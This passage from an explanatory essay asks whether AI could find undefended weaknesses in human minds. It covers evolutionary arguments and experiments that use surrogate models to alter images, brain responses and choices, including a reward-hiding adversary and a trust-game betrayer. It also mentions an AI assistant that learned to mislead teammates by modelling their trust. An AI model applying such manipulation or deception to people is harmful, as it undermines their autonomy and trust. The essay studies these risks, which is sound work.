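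Luck also affects how common a gene becomes, because some people have more children than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the gene. Biologists call this genetic drift. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when the selection coefficient is below 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one, and it is usually much smaller than the actual number of people. A common estimate for our ancestors is 10,000, so the threshold is 0.00005, five times the selection coefficient of the gene in the example.

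The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new copy of a gene eventually spreads to everyone:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where s is the selection coefficient. A gene with no effect at all has a chance of 1/(2N), or 5 in 100,000. The gene that fixes this flaw has a chance of about 6 in 100,000. If rivals exploited the flaw in every lifetime, s would be 0.01 and the chance would be about 2 in 100.

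Natural selection could remove even a rarely exploited flaw if the exploit were deadly enough. If it occurred in one lifetime in 1,000 and killed its victims before they had children, the selection coefficient would be 0.001, twenty times the threshold. Drift is also weaker now that there are billions of people, but small advantages still spread very slowly. At Bostrom and Sandberg's rate, an advantage of 0.00001 would take about 23 million years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

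An exploiter that doesn't exist yet has no victims, so it creates no selection pressure against the weaknesses it could exploit, however much harm it could do. A new kind of exploiter is therefore likely to find undefended flaws.

All of this assumes that a fix has no drawbacks, but defences usually have some. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so extra checking would take energy. In the example above, any defence that reduced a person's offspring by a fraction greater than 0.00001 would do more harm than the flaw. Richard Dawkins called this pattern the rare-enemy effect. An anglerfish, for example, dangles a lure that looks like a worm and eats the small fish that come for it. A small fish could protect itself by never approaching anything that looks like a worm, but most things that look like worms are worms, so the fish would starve.

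Dawkins had also proposed a principle that seems to point the other way. In *Arms races between and within species*, he and John Krebs argued that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Under this "life-dinner principle", whichever side is under stronger selection should pull ahead. If the principle held for persuasion, potential victims would tend to stay ahead of manipulators, at least where being fooled seriously harmed them.

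The two ideas coexisted for some forty years before anyone put them into one model, according to McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. Let there be F foxes and R rabbits. Each fox makes a attacks in a given time and succeeds in a share p of them, and m is the rate at which rabbits die of other things. The strength of selection on rabbits to escape is then

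S = aF / (mR + apF)

With a = 1, m = 1 and half of all attacks succeeding, S is 0.67 if there are as many foxes as rabbits and 0.01 if there are a hundred rabbits to each fox. Being caught is fatal in both cases, but in the second, most rabbits die of something else.

Since prey usually outnumber their predators, the rare-enemy effect is often the stronger one. In a second model, where both species evolve faster running, McLean and colleagues found that rare predators could end up catching prey on nearly every attempt. They found no corresponding case in which predators nearly always failed. Their models leave out the drawbacks of running faster and keep both population sizes constant, so the exact results shouldn't be taken too literally. But studies of food webs also find that traits for catching food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture.

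With parasites, the life-dinner principle favours the exploiter. A parasite that fails loses everything, while its host usually loses only part of its fitness, according to Frozen Evolution, a site about evolutionary biology. The cuckoo is the best-known case. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* describes how the female removes one egg from another bird's nest and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. Her chick usually hatches first, and within hours, still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs out. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves.

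Many host species have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong. Surprisingly, very few reject the chick, even when it has grown much larger than they are. Hosts seem capable of doing so, since birds make the necessary kinds of distinctions for other purposes. The most likely general reason is that parasites are too rare for rejecting chicks to be worthwhile. Throwing out eggs probably also reduces the benefit of rejecting chicks, because a host that catches most cuckoo eggs meets fewer cuckoo chicks.

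### Beetles and beer bottles

Cuckoos have had a very long time to become good at this, but beer bottles have had a similar effect by accident. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded stubbies, a squat type of beer bottle. To test this, they put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that the males would not leave unless the researchers removed them, and that one stayed on while ants bit its genitals. The beetles were not attracted by beer, because the bottles had long been dry.

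The bottles resembled female jewel beetles, which are large, shiny, orange-brown and dimpled. They were shiny and brown too, with rows of small bumps near the base, but larger than the females. The experiment is weak evidence because it involved only four bottles and six beetles, but males have since shown an interest in fluorescent safety vests as well.

Biologists call an object like this a supernormal stimulus, an artificial version of a natural signal that produces a stronger response than the real thing. When the ethologist Niko Tinbergen offered an oystercatcher, a wading bird, a choice of eggs, it tried to sit on one far bigger than its own. Something similar happens with learned responses. Suppose pigeons get food for pecking at a green light and nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower one. They later peck most at a light even greener than the one that earned them food, because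 they have learned that greener is better.

The brewery did not intend to fool beetles, so the bottle was not an exploit in the sense used here. It still shows that something less intelligent than its victim can hit a blind spot, since the bottle had no intelligence at all. Beetles are much simpler than people, though, and a cleverer animal might be harder to fool in this way.

*Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) gives reasons to doubt that natural selection would have removed such weaknesses. Its model has an actor, such as a male bird, and a reactor, such as a female deciding how much effort x to put into breeding while he is around. The actor gains x, and the reactor gains x − x². The reactor does best with an effort of 0.5, which earns her 0.25, but the actor always gains from more. If he can push her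 to 0.6, he gains 20% and she loses only 4%, so for small pushes he has much more reason to manipulate than she has to resist.

The team simulated a hundred actors and a hundred reactors over 15,000 generations. When actors could have only one appearance, reactors stayed near the best level of effort. When two or more appearances were possible, the game never settled, and the more there were, the more effort the actors extracted. This happened because selection cannot act on a reactor's response to an appearance that no actor has. Those responses drift at random, so at any moment some unused appearance is likely to draw far too much effort. When a mutation produces that appearance, it spreads. Reactors then slowly become less sensitive to it, while their responses to unused appearances keep drifting.

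In that simulation each reactor stored a separate response for every appearance. No real brain has enough memory for that, so brains have to generalise from what they know. When the team gave the reactors a small neural network that could generalise, manipulation became weaker but did not disappear. Giving the network an artificial eye with more receptors made it *easier* to manipulate on average, because an eye that sees more detail also receives more kinds of input that selection has never dealt with. A person may therefore have more blind spots than a snail. But people, unlike these networks, can reason about who is trying to fool them.

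The results most relevant to AI are those in which only one side could evolve. When the team stopped the reactors from evolving, the actors got better at manipulating them, and when it stopped the actors instead, the reactors settled on the best response. In 1996 the biologist William Rice ran a similar experiment with live fruit flies, letting males evolve while keeping females as they were. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with females that had already mated, and females housed with them died at a higher rate. Developers can retrain an AI system on its conversations with people within weeks. Human genes will not change noticeably in that time, so people can adjust only by learning.

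### Mistakes worth making

Selection can also favour a flaw. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argue that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, the best rule is to risk making the less harmful mistake often in order to avoid the more harmful one. They call this error management. Suppose someone walking through long grass hears a rustle. The table gives invented figures for the harm from each choice.

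| | A snake made the noise | The wind made the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Jump back | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 500 | 0 |

Suppose snakes cause one rustle in 100, and a snakebite does 500 times as much harm as a jump. A walker who always jumps is wrong 99 times out of 100 but suffers, on average, a fifth as much harm as one who never jumps. Jumping is the better choice whenever the chance of a snake is above one in 500.

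The rule is a good one, but it lets anyone who can rustle the grass control the walker. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, tricks meerkats in a similar way, giving false alarm calls and taking the food they leave behind when they run for cover. The meerkats would be unwise to ignore the drongo, because it also calls when there is a predator. Similarly, someone who gets a message saying that their child has been in an accident will usually act first and check later, which was the right response to most such messages in human history.

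An exploiter can also change the odds that made the rule sensible. If false alarms become so common that only one rustle in 10,000 is a snake, the average loss from staying put is 0.05, while the loss from jumping is still 1. Walkers who keep jumping then lose 20 times as much as they would by staying put. They can adjust only if they notice the change.

Error management undermines the evolutionary argument even if selection had unlimited time, because selection would keep a bias when the alternative was worse. But it is hard to know which biases arose this way, since almost any mistake can be made to look wise by assuming suitable costs. Haselton and Nettle's account is most convincing where researchers can estimate the costs independently, as they can for errors in detecting snakes, and less convincing for subtle habits of judgement.

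### Parasites and the brain

The evidence so far has mostly favoured the exploiters, but the argument that natural selection would have produced defences is much stronger where exploiters have been attacking nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, as some parasites have. Parasites can change their hosts' behaviour. The protozoan *Toxoplasma gondii* breeds in cats, and rats infected with it lose their fear of the smell of cats. The jewel wasp injects chemicals into a cockroach's brain. The cockroach then lets the wasp bite off its antennae, follows the wasp to its nest and stays still while the wasp lays an egg. The larva that hatches eats the cockroach.

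Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, argues that so much manipulation must have shaped brains as well as parasites. Manipulation of hosts has evolved independently at least 20 times, and biologists have studied the parasites' methods much more than the hosts' defences. Del Giudice proposes four kinds of defence:

- Keep parasites and their chemicals out. The blood-brain barrier, a layer of cells between the bloodstream and the brain, does some of this.
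- Make manipulation expensive. If a brain responds only to large amounts of a signalling chemical, a tiny parasite may be unable to produce enough.
- Make signals complicated. The brain and glands release many hormones in timed pulses, and the wrong rhythm can have no effect or the opposite one. In female rats, two short pulses of oestrogen a few hours apart work as well as 24 hours of continuous exposure.
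- Build brains that keep working under attack, with spare pathways and with feedback that corrects sudden changes.

He also suggests, more speculatively, that individuals may differ in their internal signals partly for protection, because a microbe that adapted to one host's signals would be worse at manipulating the next host.

The evolutionary argument predicts that humans will have defences against old and common exploiters, and the evidence on parasites fits this. There is no established case of a parasite manipulating human behaviour for its own benefit, and the most elaborate examples come from small animals such as ants and snails. Del Giudice thinks this is partly because a microbe would need a lot of resources to influence a brain as large as ours. But he presents the defences he describes as hypotheses to be tested, and they may have other explanations. The blood-brain barrier also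 keeps out ordinary poisons and infections, and pulsed hormones may save energy or carry more information. He deliberately leaves out manipulation through sights and sounds, which is how cuckoos manipulate other birds and how any chatbot would have to manipulate people.

Some of the defences have equivalents in persuasion. People differ in what convinces them, so a message that works on one person often fails on another. An AI system with a separate memory for each user could overcome this defence by learning one person's weaknesses without forgetting anyone else's, which no parasite can do.

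Defences also have drawbacks. Del Giudice notes that tighter control of a brain's signals makes the animal less flexible. Similarly, a person who believed nothing they were told would be very hard to deceive, but would also disbelieve true warnings, such as being told that a bridge was out.

### Epistemic vigilance

People do not believe everything they hear. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, including Hugo Mercier, gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the habits listeners use to screen what others tell them. Listeners judge, often without thinking about it, whether a speaker knows the subject and means well. They also compare the claim with what they already believe.

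If people had usually lost by listening to others, natural selection would have favoured those who stopped listening. Speakers would then have gained nothing by talking, and communication would have died out. People still talk all day, so listeners must have had some protection. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier uses this reasoning to argue that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. Most propaganda and advertising changes few minds, and people who repeat an absurd rumour seldom act as if they believed it.

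In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna applies the idea to AI. McKenna thinks persuasion is inherently difficult because people are alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy or has other interests at heart. Better technology may not change this, since there may be a limit to how persuadable people are. McKenna worries more that a few companies could come to supply most of the arguments people hear, even if each argument is no better than a human's.

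The evolutionary reasoning is sound, but it shows only that listening to others benefits people *on average*. Feeding the chicks in its own nest also benefits a bird on average, which is why cuckoos can survive by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Communication between people can likewise stay worthwhile for a very long time while some speakers exploit it, as long as they are rare or don't take too much. Mercier's evidence is better than the theory because it concerns what people actually believed. But it comes from human persuaders using methods that people already knew, so it is more informative about familiar tricks than about new ones.

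Vigilance also works only on what people recognise as a message. Someone who distrusts every advert may give no thought to the order of the results on a shopping site. Even in an advert, the words may matter least. Enquist and colleagues point out that road signs are plain because drivers and the authorities both want drivers to end up in the right place, while shops and restaurants put up signs that are bigger and more ornate than they need to be to inform people. The extra size and decoration act on the senses, so the sign has already drawn a customer's attention by the time they weigh up its claims.

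### A different kind of speaker

Many of the signs people use to judge a speaker are reliable only because of what humans are like. Somebody who talks fluently and in detail about kidney disease has usually studied medicine, because learning to talk like that takes years. A language model can be just as fluent about almost anything, true or false. People also treat patience as a sign of goodwill, because a person who listens to their troubles for three hours has to give up an evening, which a language model does not.

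A human liar risks a reputation, too, because neighbours talk to each other and catch people who tell them different stories. An AI system can talk to every neighbour in private and give each of them a different account. An AI system's motives are also harder to read. Customers know that a car salesman wants to sell the car, and they allow for it. A chatbot earns no commission and has no family, so its user may conclude that it has no reason to mislead anyone, even though the company that trained it might have several reasons to do so.

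A subtler problem is that people may misjudge an AI system's competence. When a stranger is very good at one difficult thing, a listener can reasonably expect them to be good at easier things in the same field. For example, an accountant who understands how offshore trusts are taxed can be trusted to do basic arithmetic. The "strange" intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of AI systems would break this pattern. If they are right, testing a system on a few hard questions, which is a sensible way to judge a person, could give people too much confidence in its other answers.

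People still have some defences. They can compare a claim with what they already know, which works equally well whether the speaker is a human or an AI. A plumber, for example, can spot a false claim about boilers as easily from a chatbot as from a person. This check fails when the listener knows too little to judge, which is likely to happen often in overseeing advanced AI. People may also be more wary of an unfamiliar kind of speaker, and some distrust a claim simply because a machine made it. This suspicion protects them but also leads them to reject good advice.

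People can also learn, and much faster than genes change. Enquist and colleagues predict that a particular advert loses its effect as consumers get used to it, and most email users have learned to ignore scams in which a supposed prince asks for help moving money. To learn from a deception, though, people have to find out that it happened. Someone who sends money to a scammer like this finds out within a few weeks, but someone a chatbot has talked into a mistaken opinion may hold it for life and never have reason to wonder where it came from.

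## Experiments that optimise inputs against people

Evolutionary reasoning can suggest where people might have undefended weaknesses, but searching for them is more direct. Since about 2018, several research groups have written programs to find pictures, rewards or sentences that push people toward a response the researchers chose in advance. These programs are worse than people at almost everything else, so they are real examples of the "otherwise sub-human" AI in the LessWrong question.

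### The surrogate method

A search like this has to try a huge number of inputs, and people are slow, expensive and quickly bored. Researchers therefore do most of the searching on a surrogate model, a trained model that responds much as people do. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of how people respond to ordinary inputs, or borrow a model that already resembles people closely enough.
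2. Search for inputs that push the model toward the chosen response.
3. Try the best of those inputs on people, and count how often they respond as intended.

For pictures, the second step uses calculus. To a computer, a photograph is a long list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. A program can work out how the surrogate's response would change if each number rose slightly. It then moves every number a little in whichever direction helps, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each round follows the rule

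new δ = Proj(δ + η∇L)

where:

- δ is the total change to the picture so far.
- L is a score for how close the surrogate is to the chosen response.
- ∇L, the gradient of L, is the direction of change that raises the score fastest.
- η is the size of each step.
- Proj shrinks the total change whenever it goes over a limit that the researchers have set.

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so a program cannot do this to a person directly. The method works only if people share the surrogate's weaknesses.

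### Pictures that change what people see

At first, people did not seem to be fooled by adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to fool image-recognition programs. The images looked normal to them. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found a small exception. They made images that fooled several recognition programs at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes too, and their mistakes tended to match those of the programs.

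Some of the same researchers later tested much smaller changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people were still sensitive to them, though far less than machines. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk by a co-author of both studies, describes one of the tests. People saw two nearly identical photographs, neither of a cat, and had to pick the one that looked more like a cat. A program had altered one so that recognition programs would label it a cat, and the other so that they would label it a truck. Even when no brightness value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the alterations biased people's choices by 2 to 3%.

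Forced choices can exaggerate such effects. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) re-examined an earlier claim that people can predict the label a machine will give to an adversarial image. They found that people were partly guessing from superficial features such as colour, and that the short list of answers helped them do so. Once the researchers controlled for this and for how the images had been selected, agreement between people and machines fell to nearly chance.

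Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by changing the surrogate. They compared a standard image-recognition artificial neural network (ANN) with three that had gone through adversarial training, in which a program keeps altering the training pictures to fool the network, and the network has to learn to label them correctly anyway. All four learned only to label photographs, without using human responses, but adversarial training had apparently made three of them more like human vision.

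The team recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes normally rest on one spot. After a brief blank screen, the viewer chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers used easy trials with a blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected for it.

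The team measured the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. Each number runs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference between two pictures is about 388. Two typical photographs differ by about 130. They focused on alterations of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects.

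Alterations designed with the standard network had almost no effect on people, as earlier research found. With the best adversarially trained network and an alteration of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When an alteration targeted a particular wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The method also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, where the figure was 55%, and on pure random noise, where it was 70%.

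It typically took about twice as large an alteration to make people err as often as a second network of the same kind. The short viewing time does not explain the disruption, which was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. However, nobody in the experiment had as long as ten seconds to study a picture or compare it with the original.

The alterations were also visible. If a change of 30 were spread evenly over a picture, every pixel value would move by about 8% of its range, or 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, ten times the smallest change in Sohl-Dickstein's talk. Because adversarially trained networks respond to features that people also use, the program tends to add things people can recognise. Someone who answers "dog" when shown a frog with many added dog-like features may be describing the picture correctly, though the answer counts as an error in the experiment.

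So the result looks more like a very efficient imitation of the target category than a hidden trigger. Blending in real photographs of that category, within the same limit, had no effect, so the program had found a much more efficient way to change what people see. A single graphics processor could alter a hundred pictures in five minutes. Gaziv and colleagues warn that malicious actors might use such knowledge to disrupt people's perception subtly and without their consent. They do not know whether every picture can be altered this way, or how many of the alterations would work on everyone.

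### Aiming at neurons

A hidden trigger would have a strong effect on the brain while looking unremarkable. The nearest example so far comes from a study of monkeys, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used it to alter a new set of photographs, which they showed to the monkey the next day.

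The team aimed to excite one recording site without disturbing its neighbours. Ordinary photographs had produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes a second at one site. The altered ones produced 514 on average, while activity at the other sites usually changed very little. The team could also produce more complicated patterns of neural activity, including one in the shape of the MIT logo. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to people.

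But the researchers have not yet tested whether the monkeys *saw* anything different. They suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same experience, so even a large change in activity might not affect behaviour. Their network also predicted that no single alteration would work on every picture. To use the method outside a laboratory, someone would have to calculate a new alteration each time the viewer's eyes moved, perhaps with augmented-reality glasses.

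Researchers studying people have mostly used brain scanners. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes artificial images that produced strong responses in chosen regions of the visual cortex, including one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies. *NeuroVolve* (2025) fits a separate model to each person's brain and generates images for that person. *MindPilot* (2026) uses feedback based on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It generates several images, scores them by how closely the resulting brain signal matches a target, and uses the best to generate more.

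Little of this amounts to manipulation. A brain area that responds to faces will respond to a picture of a face however it was made. The results mainly show that surrogate models can be accurate enough to target brain responses, though this depends on the surrogate. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models of the brain produced image changes that made sense to a person, whereas the changes from standard models left the picture looking the same. Those pictures are candidates for later experiments on people.

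### Where the surrogates go wrong

Another approach is to look for pictures that people disagree about. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that one network would classify as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 judgements of these digits from 246 people, then tuned a network to each person's answers. These individually tuned networks predicted people's choices about 5% more accurately than a network tuned to the whole group.

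The team then brought 18 people into the laboratory and showed pairs of them personalised digits, designed to look like one number to the first person and another to the second. These split pairs only about 3 percentage points more often than the general set of ambiguous digits did. When a pair did split, each person saw the intended number about 12% more often. The effects are small and the digits were already ambiguous, but each personal network had learned from only about 500 answers, far fewer than many apps collect from each user.

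A surrogate that predicts people's responses well near ordinary photographs may predict them poorly for images further away. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,008 artificial pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network might be confident that a picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car. Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture, with no time limit. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

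The networks' scores had to average 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and people had to side with one of them. A score near 50% therefore does not by itself show that a network was a poor match for people. The scores do show that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than its rivals. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

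The surrogate method is limited because the harder a program optimises against an imperfect surrogate, the more likely it is to find inputs that exploit the surrogate's own peculiarities and have no effect on people. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may also have weaknesses that nobody else shares. Experiments would tend to miss these because it is hard to target one person.

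### Steering choices with rewards

Misreading a picture for a fifth of a second usually matters little. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) applied the surrogate method to decisions instead.

Their surrogate was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They trained it to predict people's choices in a simple task by minimising

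L = −Σ log π(a)

where a is a choice that someone made and π(a) is the probability the network had given to it. The sum runs over every choice by every person. A choice the network thought 90% likely adds 0.11 to the total, and one it thought 50% likely adds 0.69, so the total falls as the predictions improve.

Next the team trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn points. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, the adversary chose what the surrogate would experience next and earned points when the surrogate behaved as intended. In two of the three tasks, the adversary could also read the surrogate's memory. When a person later took the surrogate's place, the surrogate kept running and updated its memory with each of the person's choices. The adversary used that memory as an estimate of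 the person's state of mind.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice had won a cent. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the task, so neither was better overall. The surrogate had learned from 484 people who played without an adversary. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time.

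The researchers studied the adversary's tactics by running it against the surrogate. It usually began by assigning several wins in a row to the preferred square. Once the surrogate was choosing that square regularly, the adversary used up the other square's wins when the surrogate was unlikely to choose it and see them. It also assigned wins to the preferred square only occasionally, saving the rest for later. If the surrogate began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the preferred square more often to bring it back. One simulated player tended to switch back after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary assigned a win to that square immediately after each try.

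People who fell for this learned sensibly from what they saw, but the adversary controlled what they saw, much like the questioner with the $10 notes in Legg and Hutter's game. They failed to find out that the squares were equally good, which anyone who saw the full list of wins could tell.

The second task tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar quickly, unless it was the rare shape that meant "don't press". The adversary had no information about how anyone was doing and could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, not how many there were. It spread them through the task but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a small effect, but the adversary had little control over the task.

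The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. When the team trained the adversary to maximise its own earnings, it paid back generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

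Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings as equal as possible, narrowed the gap. If someone invested 10 units, for instance, it would return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each side with 20.

Confidence tricksters also build trust and then betray it, so the weakness the program exploited was a familiar one. A more recent system, described in *Learning to Lie*, learned to do something similar in conversation. It is an AI assistant that models how much its human teammates trust it and uses this to mislead them in a trivia game. The way the adversary hid wins in the first task is less familiar, but easy to understand once someone points it out.

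The models in these experiments were small. The surrogates had no more than ten memory units. The layer sizes that Dezfouli and colleagues report imply that the adversary for the first task had fewer than 20,000 adjustable numbers, while today's large language models have many billions. The adversary did not use language, and its only information about people was how the surrogate responded to wins and losses. Having an accurate surrogate mattered more than having a sophisticated adversary. When the researchers tested an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm on the human surrogate, the bias fell from 76% to 58%.

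However, the stakes were tiny. Participants received 40 cents plus whatever they won, and had no reason to suspect an opponent or ask anyone for advice. The method also depends on people behaving the same way under manipulation as they do in ordinary play. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can push its surrogate into situations the training data did not cover, where its predictions will be poor.

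*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how this kind of steering works. The study used a two-option task and a press-or-don't-press task, with surrogates of only four units, small enough to analyse completely. If such a surrogate receives the same input repeatedly, such as an option that keeps going unrewarded, its preference settles at a resting value, called a fixed point. In the two-option task, the resting value after unrewarded choices was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 with an adversary. These values are log-odds, equivalent to probabilities of 44% and 75%, so a slight preference for one option became a strong preference for the other.

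George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the preference people keep drifting back to, rather than winning them over one choice at a time. This conclusion is about models fitted to people's choices and does not establish that anything similar happened in their brains.

The analysis could help defend people against manipulation. A person's resting preference before any manipulation predicted how far the adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60, so it accounted for about a third of the differences between people. The 36% who resisted started out almost indifferent between the options. George and colleagues propose checking for manipulation by fitting a tiny model to each user's behaviour records and looking for resting preferences outside the normal range. A company or a regulator could run this check, but users could not, because they see only their own history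 and have no normal range to compare it with.

### Choosing sentences for the brain

AI systems mostly influence people through language. The closest equivalent of the image experiments for language is *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). The language network is a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond to speech and writing. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers then fitted a formula that used the internal representation of each sentence in GPT2-XL, an older language model, to predict how strongly the network responded.

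They used the formula to score about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other collections, then picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original thousand. The high-scoring sentences produced a response 86% stronger than ordinary ones, and the low-scoring sentences a response 98% weaker. In four other people, who read the sentences grouped by type, the differences were 13% and 57%.

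Of the chosen sentences, "We were sitting on the couch" barely activated the network, while "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes" activated it strongly. Tuckute and colleagues found that surprising wording and faulty grammar explained much of the difference. That is to be expected, since garbled sentences take more work to read. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the strongly activating sentences made anyone believe or do anything, and a persuader would have little reason to use them.

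The team also tried writing new sentences by altering random ones step by step, as the image experiments do with pictures. These sentences raised the response by 57% but could not lower it, probably because many had turned into lists of words, unlike the text used to train the formula. Searching real sentences worked better because they resembled that text.

### Illusions by design, and one accident

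All these programs find their inputs by searching. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different method, in which researchers first understand part of the brain and then work out what would fool it. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists illusions that would have been almost impossible to find fifty years ago except by luck. One is the scintillating starburst of 2021, whose designers drew on decades of research into brightness and illusory outlines. Another, published in 2022, is a dark shape that looks like an expanding hole. It makes viewers' pupils widen as if the viewers were about to enter a dark place.

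Researchers used a model of how the brain encodes colour to correctly predict "chimerical" colours, which no object reflects and hardly anyone had seen before. People can see them after tiring some of the colour-sensitive cells in their eyes. For instance, someone who stares at bright yellow and then looks at black may see a blue that seems as dark as the black.

These examples support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a better understanding of the brain leads to new tricks, but some are weaker than others. If Anyone Builds It concedes that one of them, the Pinna-Brelstaff illusion, owes more to computers than to biology. None of the illusions makes people do anything. The expanding hole comes closest because it widens people's pupils involuntarily, but that is far from changing a decision.

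Images can have much more violent effects, even unintentionally. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed an explosion as red and blue flashes, about twelve a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, with symptoms including seizures, vomiting and temporary loss of vision. Many had never had a seizure before. Thousands more reported feeling ill over the next few days, though alarm at the news coverage may explain some of those reports.

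Like the beer bottles that attracted beetles, the flashes were not an exploit. Doctors already knew that flashing lights can cause seizures in some people. Broadcasters in Japan responded with rules about flashing images, which was easy once they knew what to avoid. Several million people watched the episode and nearly all were unharmed, so an experiment that tested the flashes on a hundred people and reported the average would probably have found no effect.

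Most of these studies report averages over small groups. An average bias of 2% might mean that everyone is slightly susceptible, or that a few people are extremely susceptible and the rest not at all. The difference matters because a system that talks to millions of people could look for those few.

### Can anyone predict a brain?

There may be a limit to how precisely any system, however intelligent, can steer a person. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, base this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example, and forecasts become useless after about ten days. Better measurements help surprisingly little. If errors double every day, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because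 ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is impossible to remove.

Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, although they acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly how someone would respond to every possible remark. That would make it harder to "hack" a person and keep precise control of them for a long time.

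But a slight change in the odds may be enough to steer people. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, yet it makes money reliably from an edge of 2.7% on a wheel with a single zero. The faintest alterations in Sohl-Dickstein's talk produced a bias of about that size. Tuckute and colleagues could not predict the response to any particular sentence well (the correlation between predicted and measured responses was only 0.43), but they could still choose 250 sentences that excited the brain much more than average. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details are not. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics may also shift unpredictably, and a brain could be such a system.

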